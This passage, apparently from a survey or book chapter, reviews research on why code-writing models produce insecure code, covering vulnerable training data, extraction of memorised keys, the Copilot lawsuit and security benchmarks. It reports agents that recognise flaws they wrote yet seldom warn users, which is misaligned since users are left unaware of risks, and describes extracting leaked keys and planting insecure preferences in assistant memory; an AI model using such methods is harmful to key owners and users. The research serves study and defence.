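Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, filtered Py150k, a set of 150,000 Python files from GitHub, to find clean examples for training models to write safer code. They first removed files that were too short, too long or impossible to parse. Three static analysers then reported 42,753 vulnerabilities in 26,147 of the remaining 140,668 files, or nearly one in five. Cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, made up 18 per cent of the reports, and SQL injection 15 per cent.

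These are warnings from analysers, not successful attacks, so the share of files an attacker could exploit may be well above or below one in five.

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) provides stronger evidence by tracing files in The Stack v2 through the histories of public projects. About 17 per cent of the files had a newer version, and 17 per cent of those updates fixed bugs, including 6,947 known vulnerabilities from the CVE list. The projects' own programmers had found and fixed these flaws, but the training data still held the old versions. The method only finds flaws that somebody has already fixed, so it can't detect any in abandoned projects, which are common on GitHub.

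Public code also contains passwords and access keys, because programmers type them into a file while testing and forget to take them out. Web pages, which supply much of the text for general models, contain them too. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked keys, searched a December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI companies train on. It reported almost 12,000 keys and passwords that still worked. BigCode trained a separate model to find names, email addresses, keys and passwords in the code StarCoder would learn from, and masked them. This reduces the risk, but such a detector will miss some secrets.

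### Measuring what a model has memorised

The presence of a password in the training data does not mean that the model can repeat it. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave the standard test. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a prefix p and a continuation s. Give the model p and have it choose the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extractable if the output is exactly s. For N passages, the extraction rate is:

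rate = (number of passages where model(p) = s) / N

Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of The Pile. They gave the model prefixes of up to a few hundred tokens and tested whether it reproduced the next 50. Memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and the length of the prefix. Removing duplicates from the training data therefore protects secrets as well as saving computing time.

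An exact match is not always evidence of memorization. A model can complete `for(i=0;i<10` correctly because thousands of programs contain the same line. But a random key of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so a model that produces the right one must have been trained on it. Testing for exact matches can also undercount memorization, since it misses a copied function with one renamed variable and passages that the model would have reproduced from a different prefix.

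Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, extracted 47 per cent of their samples from the largest CodeGen model. The figure is so high mainly because they had first selected passages that looked extractable. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, used a method that needs no prefixes from the training data. They had the CodeParrot model generate 20,000 outputs, searched the training files for matches, and found 40,125 memorised pieces of code, about two per output. These outputs are closer to what an ordinary user might receive, though many of the memorised pieces were harmless boilerplate.

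For closed products, researchers have to guess what was in the training data. In *Do Not Give Away My Secrets*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) took GitHub files containing passwords or keys, deleted these secrets and asked Copilot to fill the gaps. Copilot produced 2,702 strings in the right format. At least 3.6 per cent of them were real strings from GitHub, and two keys that the team obtained in the study still worked. Most of the others were probably made up. The danger to any one programmer is small, but an attacker can easily repeat the request, and the owner of a leaked key can only prevent its misuse by cancelling it.

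In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) ran a similar test with known vulnerabilities. They gave Copilot the code that came just before a flaw in a real project. It reproduced the flaw about 33 per cent of the time and the later repair about 25 per cent of the time. Otherwise it wrote something else. Both versions may have been in Copilot's training data. The experiment used an early version of the product, so the percentages are out of date. It still shows that having the repair in the training data does not guarantee that a model will use it.

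Models also repeat calls to outdated library functions, such as Python's `ssl.wrap_socket`. This function sets up an encrypted connection without checking that the server is the intended one. Python's developers advised against it from 2018 and later removed it, but years of public code still use it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested seven models on 145 outdated functions and their replacements in eight Python libraries. All seven suggested outdated functions, and did so much more often when the surrounding code was old. Most outdated calls are a nuisance rather than a vulnerability. Agents can often correct them by running the program and reading the error, but an insecure function that still works produces no error.

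To detect copying of licensed code, researchers look for matches too long and specific to be coincidence. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models in *LiCoEval* and found that even the best produced such matches in 0.88 to 2.01 per cent of cases. Most models failed to name the right licence when asked, especially for copyleft code. GitHub offers Copilot users a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code, but such a filter cannot reliably catch copies with changed names.

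### The Copilot lawsuit

In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Codex and Copilot. Their complaint includes examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word, without the authors' names or licence terms. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023. The programmers kept pursuing one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence notice, from a work. The claim was valuable because the law sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. Tigar dismissed it as well, and in September 2024 he let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was over. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024)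 notes that this was one of the first such appeals about AI.

The programmers lost the appeal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted that they faced a substantial risk of harm and had the right to sue (Miller, 2026). But Judge Miller reasoned that a model which writes new text without a notice has not removed one. Under this reading, a model does not break the DMCA by generating lines from a programmer's file without the licence, though a person who deletes the licence from that file may.

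The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had stripped the notices from their code before training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier. Another case that raises it properly could still succeed.

The ruling has pleased some defenders of open software and worried others. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, because it stops a narrow law from becoming a broad new source of liability. In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative said the court had not decided whether the companies honoured the programmers' licences. Two claims for breach of contract remain before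 the lower court. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy pointed out that the judges left open whether generating the code is ordinary copyright infringement.

American courts have not settled the separate question of whether companies may train models on copyrighted code without permission. Ross Intelligence trained a legal research tool on summaries from the legal database Westlaw, and a panel of another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that this was not protected by "fair use", the exception that allows some copying without permission. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full court to reconsider. A final decision in that case would not bind the Ninth Circuit, where the Copilot lawsuit continues.

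## Why models that know the rules still write insecure code

When asked why it is dangerous to join a user's text into a database query, a current model usually answers correctly and gives an example attack. The same model may still write such a query itself. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which can all be true at once.

### Training on common patterns

Suppose a model writing the item search from earlier has reached `query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = `. If the next token is a question mark, the program will use placeholders. If it is an apostrophe, the program will join the user's text into the query. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the programs in the training data that reach this point continue with the apostrophe. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the model gives the apostrophe a probability of q, its average loss at this token is:

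loss(q) = −0.2 log₂ q − 0.8 log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.72 bits, when the model gives the apostrophe a probability of q = 0.2. A model that gave it a probability of 0.01 would write much safer code, but its loss would be 1.34 bits, so training would push the probability back towards 0.2.

At q = 0.2, one run in five produces the unsafe query. If an application contains ten such queries and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe query is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. In practice the choices are not independent, because the model predicts each query from text that includes the queries it has already written. Some applications will therefore contain many unsafe queries and others none.

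Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the apostrophe's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, and at T = 0 the model always picks the more likely token, which here is the safe one. But when the unsafe form is more likely, a low temperature makes the model choose it more often. If its probability is 0.6, it rises to about 0.69 at T = 0.5 and to 1 at T = 0.

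Later training that rewards code for passing functional tests does not solve the problem either, because both versions of the query pass.

Blain and Noiseux (2026) give an example of an unsafe form that seems to dominate in *Broken by Default*. They ran seven models at temperature 0 on 500 security-sensitive tasks. In C programs that store n whole numbers, all seven wrote lines like `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves four bytes per number, without first checking that n was small enough. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 2³². If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program reserves only four bytes and then writes more than a billion numbers.

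Blain and Noiseux attribute the missing check to public C code, which they say mostly lacks it, though they give no count. They used an analysis tool from a company they founded. The tool assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most computers now use 64-bit sizes, for which this value of n would not wrap, so their count of exploitable programs is probably too high. Even so, the omission was common to models from five companies.

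*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. That analysis found that at least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. Shared training data would explain the similarity, but C also makes certain mistakes easy for anyone to make.

Imitation of human code may not fully explain why models write insecure code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes a comparison in which C code from GPT-4o had 11.2 per cent more security warnings than human solutions to the same programming puzzles. A model that only reproduced average human code should have done about as well as the humans, unless the published solutions were better than average.

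Chance also matters more for some flaws than others. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that changing one character in a request can turn secure output into vulnerable output. The researchers also used a model's internal state just before it began writing to predict whether the code would be vulnerable. Their predictions ranked a vulnerable case above a safe one 75% of the time for flaws in handling input, which need a change to the program's structure, and 67% of the time for flaws that depend on a single word or value. Random guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers conclude that the model largely settles structural choices before it starts and leaves single words to sampling. The difference between the two rates is modest, so this is a tendency at most.

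### Requests that leave out security

"Let users search their own items by name" is a normal way to describe a feature. It does not mention attackers, and both versions of the query satisfy it. Researchers can test how much this matters by adding a request for secure code to the prompt.

In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote safe code 21.8 per cent of the time without the sentence and 84.3 per cent of the time with it. The first figure exaggerates the problem because some tasks told the model to use an unsafe function such as `strcpy`, and a model that obeyed usually failed. A trained classifier judged whether the code was safe, and it agreed with human labels on only 84 per cent of a sample of generated programs.

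Other researchers found much less improvement. Blain and Noiseux repeated 50 of their tasks with a security instruction, and *CIPHER* (2026) compared neutral and security-focused requests for cryptographic code from seven models. Patir and colleagues used CWEval, a set of short tasks with both functional and security tests. The table shows the share of successful results in each experiment.

| Study and models | What counts as success | No security request | With security request |
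|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, six commercial models | classifier labels the code safe | 21.8% | 84.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, six open-weight models | one of ten attempts passes all CWEval tests | 49.7% | 61.9% |
| Patir and colleagues, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | a single attempt passes all CWEval tests | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Patir and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | a single attempt passes all CWEval tests | 41.2% | 42.9% |
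| Blain and Noiseux, five models | analysis tool finds no flaw | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| *CIPHER*, seven models | no flaw detected | 25.8% | 28.3% |

The experiments used different tasks, models and checks, so it is unclear from the table which of these caused the results to vary. However, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Qwen2.5-14B were given the same tests, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the stronger model, gained far more. Blain and Noiseux also found almost no change in memory handling. They think code that omits the necessary check is too common in training data for a general instruction to overcome.

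Models therefore write some insecure code because users do not mention security, but a large share of it remains when users ask for secure code. These experiments also do not measure how often real users ask.

### Copying the surrounding code

Hindle and colleagues found that programs are easiest to predict from other code in the same project. Coding agents exploit this by reading a project before they add to it. Doing so helps them use the right names and functions, but it also exposes them to the project's mistakes.

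In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the code nearby. In their first experiment, agents built a new web backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks. The project also held up to five finished applications that the new backend did not need. Each finished application had a secure and an insecure version, both of which worked correctly.

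Three agents, running GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each task three times. The researchers measured the functional-and-secure rate, the share of attempts that worked and withstood every attack in the tests. Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbouring code lowered this rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4, a gap of 7.8 points.

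A drop of 3.4 points is about ten of each agent's 288 attempts. Chance could produce a drop that size for a single agent, although all three declined.

The second experiment gives much stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places where programmers had once made a memory error in five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. They deleted the code there and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was not. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original error no longer did so.

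Five agents succeeded less often beside insecure code than beside secure code, by an average of 35.4 percentage points and by at least 25. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts beside secure code and 42 per cent beside insecure code. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which took part only in this experiment, also did worse beside insecure code.

One task came from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The agent had to add two bytes to the end of a file path, which is safe only if there is room for them. Another file in the project did almost the same thing, with a length check in one version of the task and without it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and included the check only when the file had it.

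The 35.4-point gap corresponds to the 7.8-point gap in the first experiment, not to the 3.4-point drop. The C and C++ tasks had no version without similar code, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap came from bad examples hurting and how much from good ones helping. Sun and colleagues also chose tasks that had a close match elsewhere in the project. Only 253 of the 804 candidates they searched had one, so the average effect on everyday work is probably smaller.

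Bad code might lead a model to write worse code in general, or it might supply a specific pattern to copy. To test this, the researchers surrounded the backend tasks with applications whose flaws could not occur in the application being written. The results changed little and in no consistent direction, which suggests that the models copy specific patterns.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. With a warning about existing bugs or a general request for security, the gap was between 11 and 32 points. In the backend tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the agents seem to have relied less on existing code whether or not it was secure.

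Afterwards, Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents why they had written the vulnerable C and C++ code that way. In 76.5 per cent of cases, the agent's answer was that it had followed another part of the project that contained a similar flaw. Models may make up plausible explanations for their choices afterwards, but these answers agree with the experiment.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, reached a different conclusion. They gave six models either a vulnerable function or its repaired version and asked for new code. Across 200 such functions, the vulnerable examples increased the number of flaws by only 1.0 to 5.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that models repeat flaws because of patterns learned in training, regardless of the example. But an experiment of this size could easily miss an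 effect as small as the one in the backend tasks. The models also saw only one short function at a time and did not have to fit their code into a project.

### Preferences saved in memory

Some assistants keep notes about a user and apply them in later conversations. A programmer may turn off a security check while debugging, tell the assistant to remember the change, and later forget having given that instruction.

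In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok to remember insecure preferences "for ease of debugging", then requested code in a new conversation. The vulnerability rate rose for every assistant in all five programming languages, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. These figures are close to a worst case because each saved preference named the weakness that the next task tested. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini in mid-2025, using models that are now old.

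ChatGPT mentioned the saved preference in only 2.3 per cent of its Python answers, and Gemini in only 10.3 per cent. When the researchers typed the same preference into the request, both mentioned it more than half the time. ChatGPT also warned about its vulnerable programs less often when the preference was in memory (27.6 per cent) than when it was in the request (67.4 per cent).

Chen and colleagues emphasise a different comparison: warnings rose by less than vulnerabilities did. This is weaker evidence, because the warning rate is a share of the vulnerable programs, and there is no reason to expect it to rise with their number.

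### Knowing a rule and applying it

The agents in the C and C++ experiment could often find the flaws they had just copied. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. They rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in its final message in 11.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Blain and Noiseux found much the same with older models, which recognised 70 of 89 flaws in their own code.

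These results show that the model could recognise the flaw when asked "Does it contain any bugs?" The question is itself a hint, so they do not show that the model had noticed the flaw while writing the code.

Patir and colleagues studied this difference in three layers. In the first, they tested models' knowledge with 6,382 questions based on 456 secure coding rules. The rules come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, and the CERT standards for C and C++. The questions cover what a rule says, why breaking it is dangerous, how to follow it and when it applies. In one question, a website shows a user somebody else's profile, and the model must choose whether the cause is unchecked input or a missing permission check.

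One language model wrote the questions and another checked them. Human reviewers judged 93 per cent of the reference answers correct in a sample of 100. The four models in the main study averaged at least 86 per cent on every set of rules. They scored highest on OWASP's rules and lowest on questions about why breaking the C and C++ rules is dangerous.

In the second layer the models write code for CWEval and for BaxBench, which attacks complete web backends.

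| System | Knowledge score | CWEval: works | CWEval: works and is secure | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6 | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 92.3 | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as an agent | 92.3 | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

Patir and colleagues subtract the functional-and-secure rate from the knowledge score and report average gaps of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. These gaps are hard to interpret because a model can guess many of the quiz answers but cannot produce a working web application by guessing, and most of Qwen's BaxBench programs did not work, whether or not they were secure. Looking only at working programs is more informative. On CWEval, about 40 per cent of Qwen's working programs were insecure, as were 29 per cent of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's.

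The third layer examines how the working programs defended themselves. For each attack, the researchers listed the combinations of rules that should stop it, then had language models judge whether the program followed one of them. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Follows the rules? | Stops the attack? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | yes | yes | a login query passes the name and password separately from the command |
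| Secure by other means | no | yes | a program checks that a file is inside the permitted folder, a defence missing from the list |
| Compliant but vulnerable | yes | no | a program checks that text for a web header is valid, but allows the line breaks that the attack uses |
| Actuation failure | no | no | a program puts a user's text into a web page unchanged |

Principled success was the most common outcome, followed by security by other means, with 1,100 cases, and compliant but vulnerable code, with 287. The judging had an estimated accuracy of 82 per cent against human labels, so the distinction between these outcomes matters more than the exact counts. The program that checked a web header applied the rule "validate input", but the rule was too general to specify what to check for. A reminder to validate input would not have fixed that program, though a reminder might well have helped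 with the one that left the user's text unchanged.

### Does more knowledge lead to safer code?

Patir and colleagues compared ten models and found that those with higher knowledge scores tended to write more secure code. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 for CWEval and 0.63 for BaxBench. Only the CWEval result was statistically significant.

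The correlation for CWEval depends heavily on three models. CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and PurpCodeRL were the only ones to score below 90 on knowledge, and they also wrote the least secure code. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores drops to about 0.14. The other seven scored between 90.1 and 92.3 on knowledge, but their functional-and-secure rates ranged from 40.3 to 60.5 per cent.

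Even a strong correlation would not show that knowledge was the cause, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both quizzes and programming. Three of the ten models are also versions of the same model, so they are not independent evidence. A model probably needs some knowledge of a rule to apply it reliably, but above a certain level other things clearly matter more. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's CWEval result rose from 60.5 to 91.6 per cent when it ran as an agent, although the underlying model was the same.

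Xu and colleagues tested the cause more directly. Before a model wrote any code, they had another model identify the task's likely weaknesses and added these to the request. On four open-weight models, the share of code that their classifier judged safe rose from 33.9 per cent with a general security request to 91.2 per cent with the added weaknesses. Extra talk of security was not enough, since adding randomly chosen weaknesses produced only 44.2 per cent. Giving only the names and catalogue numbers of the relevant weaknesses, with no explanation or advice, still produced 88.0 per cent, so the models must already have known how to avoid most of these flaws.

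However, the models had not worked out for themselves which flaws to avoid, which also takes knowledge. The gains were smaller when measured with real tests instead of the classifier. On CWEval, naming the risks raised the share of tasks where at least one of ten answers was both correct and secure from 61.9 to 69.6 per cent.

Patir and colleagues added the relevant rules to the request. Compared with a plain request, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 percentage points, but fewer programs worked, so the share of all programs that both worked and were secure fell by 1.1 points. They saw the same problem when they asked models to criticise and improve their own code. In one task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a stronger form of encryption, and the program that had to decrypt the result could no longer read it.

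## Measuring how often generated code is insecure

Published rates of insecure code depend heavily on choices such as whether researchers run the code or only scan it. Patir and colleagues counted the switch to stronger encryption as a failure because they had run the code, whereas researchers who only scanned it for weak encryption would have counted it as a success. Since 2021, researchers have moved from scanning short snippets to attacking complete applications.

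### The first Copilot study

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and four colleagues measured how often GitHub Copilot wrote vulnerable code. They wrote 89 scenarios based on the weaknesses in MITRE's Top 25 list. Most were unfinished C or Python programs in which the next few lines could easily contain a particular flaw. Copilot completed each scenario many times, and the researchers checked the results with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, and inspected some by hand. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Kadam and many others still cite this figure.

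Pearce and colleagues chose these tasks because they were risky. A programmer doing ordinary work would encounter such situations less often, so the study does not show that 40 per cent of all Copilot's code was vulnerable. In a study published in 2024, Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python scenarios with a later version of Copilot, and the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from about 37 to 27 per cent.

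Tony and colleagues turned the scenarios into plain-English requests that researchers could give to any chatbot. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal gave 81 of these requests to seven assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. One request was for a web page that returns an image by name. Google's Gemini wrote code that opened whatever file the visitor named, so a visitor who asked for `../../etc/passwd` could read a system file. IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access to files outside the image folder.

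All seven assistants wrote vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. The severity mostly reflects the requests rather than the assistants, because the requests were designed to provoke 12 types of weakness, 11 of which are rated critical or high.

CodeQL distinguished the two image programs correctly, but it found no examples of six of the 12 weaknesses. It had no rules for three of them. For the other three, including SQL injection, either the code didn't contain the weaknesses or the rules missed them. Morkonda and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to look for all six. Because GPT-4o was one of the tested models, it was also checking its own code.

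### Counting an analyser's warnings

Meta's CyberSecEval, from 2023, made this kind of test larger and fully automatic. A program with 189 rules scans each model's output for insecure patterns. Its authors checked a sample by hand and reported a precision of 96 per cent (the share of warnings that were right) and a recall of 79 per cent (the share of vulnerable programs that the rules caught). With those two numbers, one can correct the raw count:

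true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision / recall

If the rules flag 30 programs in 100, about 29 of the warnings are correct, and the true number of vulnerable programs is about 36. That estimate depends on the recall figure being accurate. Kadam notes that CWEval, a rival test, reran the analysis on 1,916 vulnerable samples from CyberSecEval and found that it flagged only 562, or 29 per cent. With that recall, the same 30 warnings would mean that about 98 programs in 100 were vulnerable. The rerun used snippets taken from their original files, which may have made the flaws harder to detect, and neither recall figure comes from an independent audit. It is therefore hard to turn a count of warnings into a rate of vulnerable programs.

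### Attacking the running program

CWEval, from 2025, has 119 short tasks in five languages, covering 31 types of weakness. Its prompts never mention security, and its tests run the generated function. To detect the flaw in Gemini's image page, for instance, a test creates real files, requests one that the program should refuse to return, and checks the response.

BaxBench, from the same year, tests models on writing complete web backends. It combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and attacks each finished server over the network. For a server that converts ZIP files, for example, the tests check whether a malicious file can make it reveal a secret or overwrite its own data. The attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working backends.

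SusVibes tests coding agents on 186 tasks in real Python projects. Each task comes from a change that fixed a vulnerability. Agents have to write about 175 lines per task on average, compared with about ten in CWEval. Most of the working solutions were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

All these tests check only for attacks that somebody thought of, so the share of programs that pass is an upper bound on the share that are secure, as Sun and colleagues point out.

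Some security tests do not attempt an attack. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the SALLM collection that is meant to check whether a program refuses to delete a protected file. The test checks for the right error message but not whether the file is still there. A test in SusVibes checks whether the program calls a particular protective function, so it could reject a program that is safe for another reason.

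### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. They took 115 from the public CVE list. Five security experts created the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. The benchmark covers seven programming languages and 24 types of weakness, including 21 of MITRE's 2025 Top 25.

For each vulnerability, the researchers had both the vulnerable program and a repaired one. They deleted the code that had contained the flaw and asked an agent to write a replacement. They created 450 tasks by deleting three different amounts of code: the affected functions (155 lines on average), the affected files (1,782 lines), or a large part of the project (4,120 lines). The agent received a description of what the missing code should do, which fit the vulnerable and repaired versions equally well and contained nothing about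 security.

After the agent finishes, hidden tests check whether the program works and then attack it, with about 11 functional tests and seven attacks per vulnerability. Wu and colleagues accepted a set of tests only if the functional tests passed on both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the original program, and the attacks succeeded against only the vulnerable one.

They also checked their own tests by adding the repair to the vulnerable program as comments, which a computer ignores. The flaw was still there, so any test that passed this program was checking the text of the code instead of what the program did. Many of the tests in the collection they started from had this fault, and the experts rewrote them.

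Six agents each attempted every task once, at their highest reasoning setting (or the nearest available), without internet access. Wu and colleagues also removed the projects' histories so the agents could not look up the repair. The last column of the table comes from a second run, described below.

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Vulnerable share of working code | Works and is secure, with a security reminder |
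|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% | not tested |

The second column of figures is the functional-and-secure rate, as a share of all 450 tasks. The share of working code that is vulnerable follows from the first two columns:

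vulnerable share of working code = 1 − (functional-and-secure rate / working rate)

GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working program in 401 of the 450 tasks (89.1 per cent), and 111 of those programs also withstood the attacks (24.7 per cent of all tasks). The other 290, about 72 per cent of the working programs, were vulnerable, and a vibe coder who tried them would have found them satisfactory and kept them.

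The differences between the agents are smaller than their ranking suggests. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by two tasks, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low rate comes from programs that did not work, since its working code was vulnerable as often as GLM-5.3's. On the 271 tasks where all six agents produced working code, five agents' code was secure 25 to 28 per cent of the time. Only Kimi K3's was clearly worse, at 17 per cent.

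Wu and colleagues found no sign that agents neglect security when they have more code to write. They report that the functional-and-secure rate, which counts code that both works and is secure, stays flat or rises with size for every model. Their figures do not quite support that, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 22.7 per cent on functions to 16.0 per cent on large parts of projects. But its code also worked less often, with the rate falling from 84.0 to 61.3 per cent, so the secure share of its working code hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 20.0 to 30.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the design that caused the flaw, while one that starts afresh can choose its own design.

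Avoiding a flaw once was weak evidence that an agent would avoid it again. Claude Fable 5, the most consistent agent, avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 12 per cent of cases. On 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six agents produced a secure solution.

These rates do not apply to everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues favoured CVE candidates from larger projects and those whose repairs had changed more files and lines. The projects' own programmers had originally made each of these mistakes, so the results do not show that agents are worse than people. The attacks also look for only one known vulnerability in each program, so they may miss others that an agent introduced.

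Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen team. They used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the test and also included it among the six models they tested. It ranked in the middle, which gives no reason to suspect that it had an advantage.

### Which flaws agents avoid

| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Works and is secure | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 24 | 34.3% | make the program crash, or read or write data outside its limits |
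| File paths and uploads | 24 | 24.3% | reach or plant files outside the permitted folder |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% | have input run as a command, query or script |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 7 | 19.0% | send data that makes the program create harmful objects |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | use data or functions that belong to somebody else |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% | supply values the program should have rejected |
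| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% | make the server fetch a file or address of the attacker's choice |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | read data that the program should have withheld |

The percentages combine all six agents. For information exposure, 0.7 per cent is a single success in 144 attempts.

Within the injection group, the rate was 34.7 per cent for operating system command injection and 19.4 per cent for SQL injection, even though SQL injection has a simple remedy. Only eight of the vulnerabilities were SQL injections, and they came from large projects with complicated queries, so the 19.4 per cent figure may not apply to a simple item search.

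Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the protection belongs. A programmer writing a loop over a list can see that the list might be empty, and a careful one will check. But to prevent information exposure, the programmer has to know who will use the program and what they are allowed to see, which is often not evident from the code.

One task came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server. Each agent had to write a function that fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's disk. The repaired version first checks that the file is inside the folder for models. All six agents left this check out. GPT-5.6 Sol's function passed all 12 functional tests, but all 11 attacks on it succeeded, including one that read the server's list of user accounts.

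Whether this should count as the agent's mistake is debatable. The description specified how to find and read the file but did not mention that some files were off limits. An employee with the same instructions might have asked about this, but the agents had nobody to ask. Still, a server that lets strangers read any file on its disk is dangerous regardless of the instructions, and a vibe coder is unlikely to write better instructions.

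### The configuration importer

In another task, Kimi K3 took a lot of care but still missed a flaw. It had to rebuild part of a Java application that imports settings from a ZIP archive. The settings are in YAML, a text format for lists and named values, and according to the task description, the program should parse each file "as YAML into a mapping".

Kimi K3 read 11 other files in the project, wrote a 207-line class, and then wrote its own tests. These showed that a damaged archive would produce an empty import and a success message, so the agent fixed the error and added more tests. All 33 of its checks passed, as did the 14 hidden functional tests.

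Kimi K3 had used `new Yaml().load(text)` to read the settings. In this project's version of the YAML library, if a file contains a tag that names a Java class, that call creates an object of that class. All four hidden attacks exploited this. Three uploaded settings that created a file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an address the attacker controlled. An attacker who can do these things can often take over the server.

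Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor`, which rejects such tags, and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile. None of Kimi K3's 33 checks involved a malicious archive, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

### Adding a security reminder

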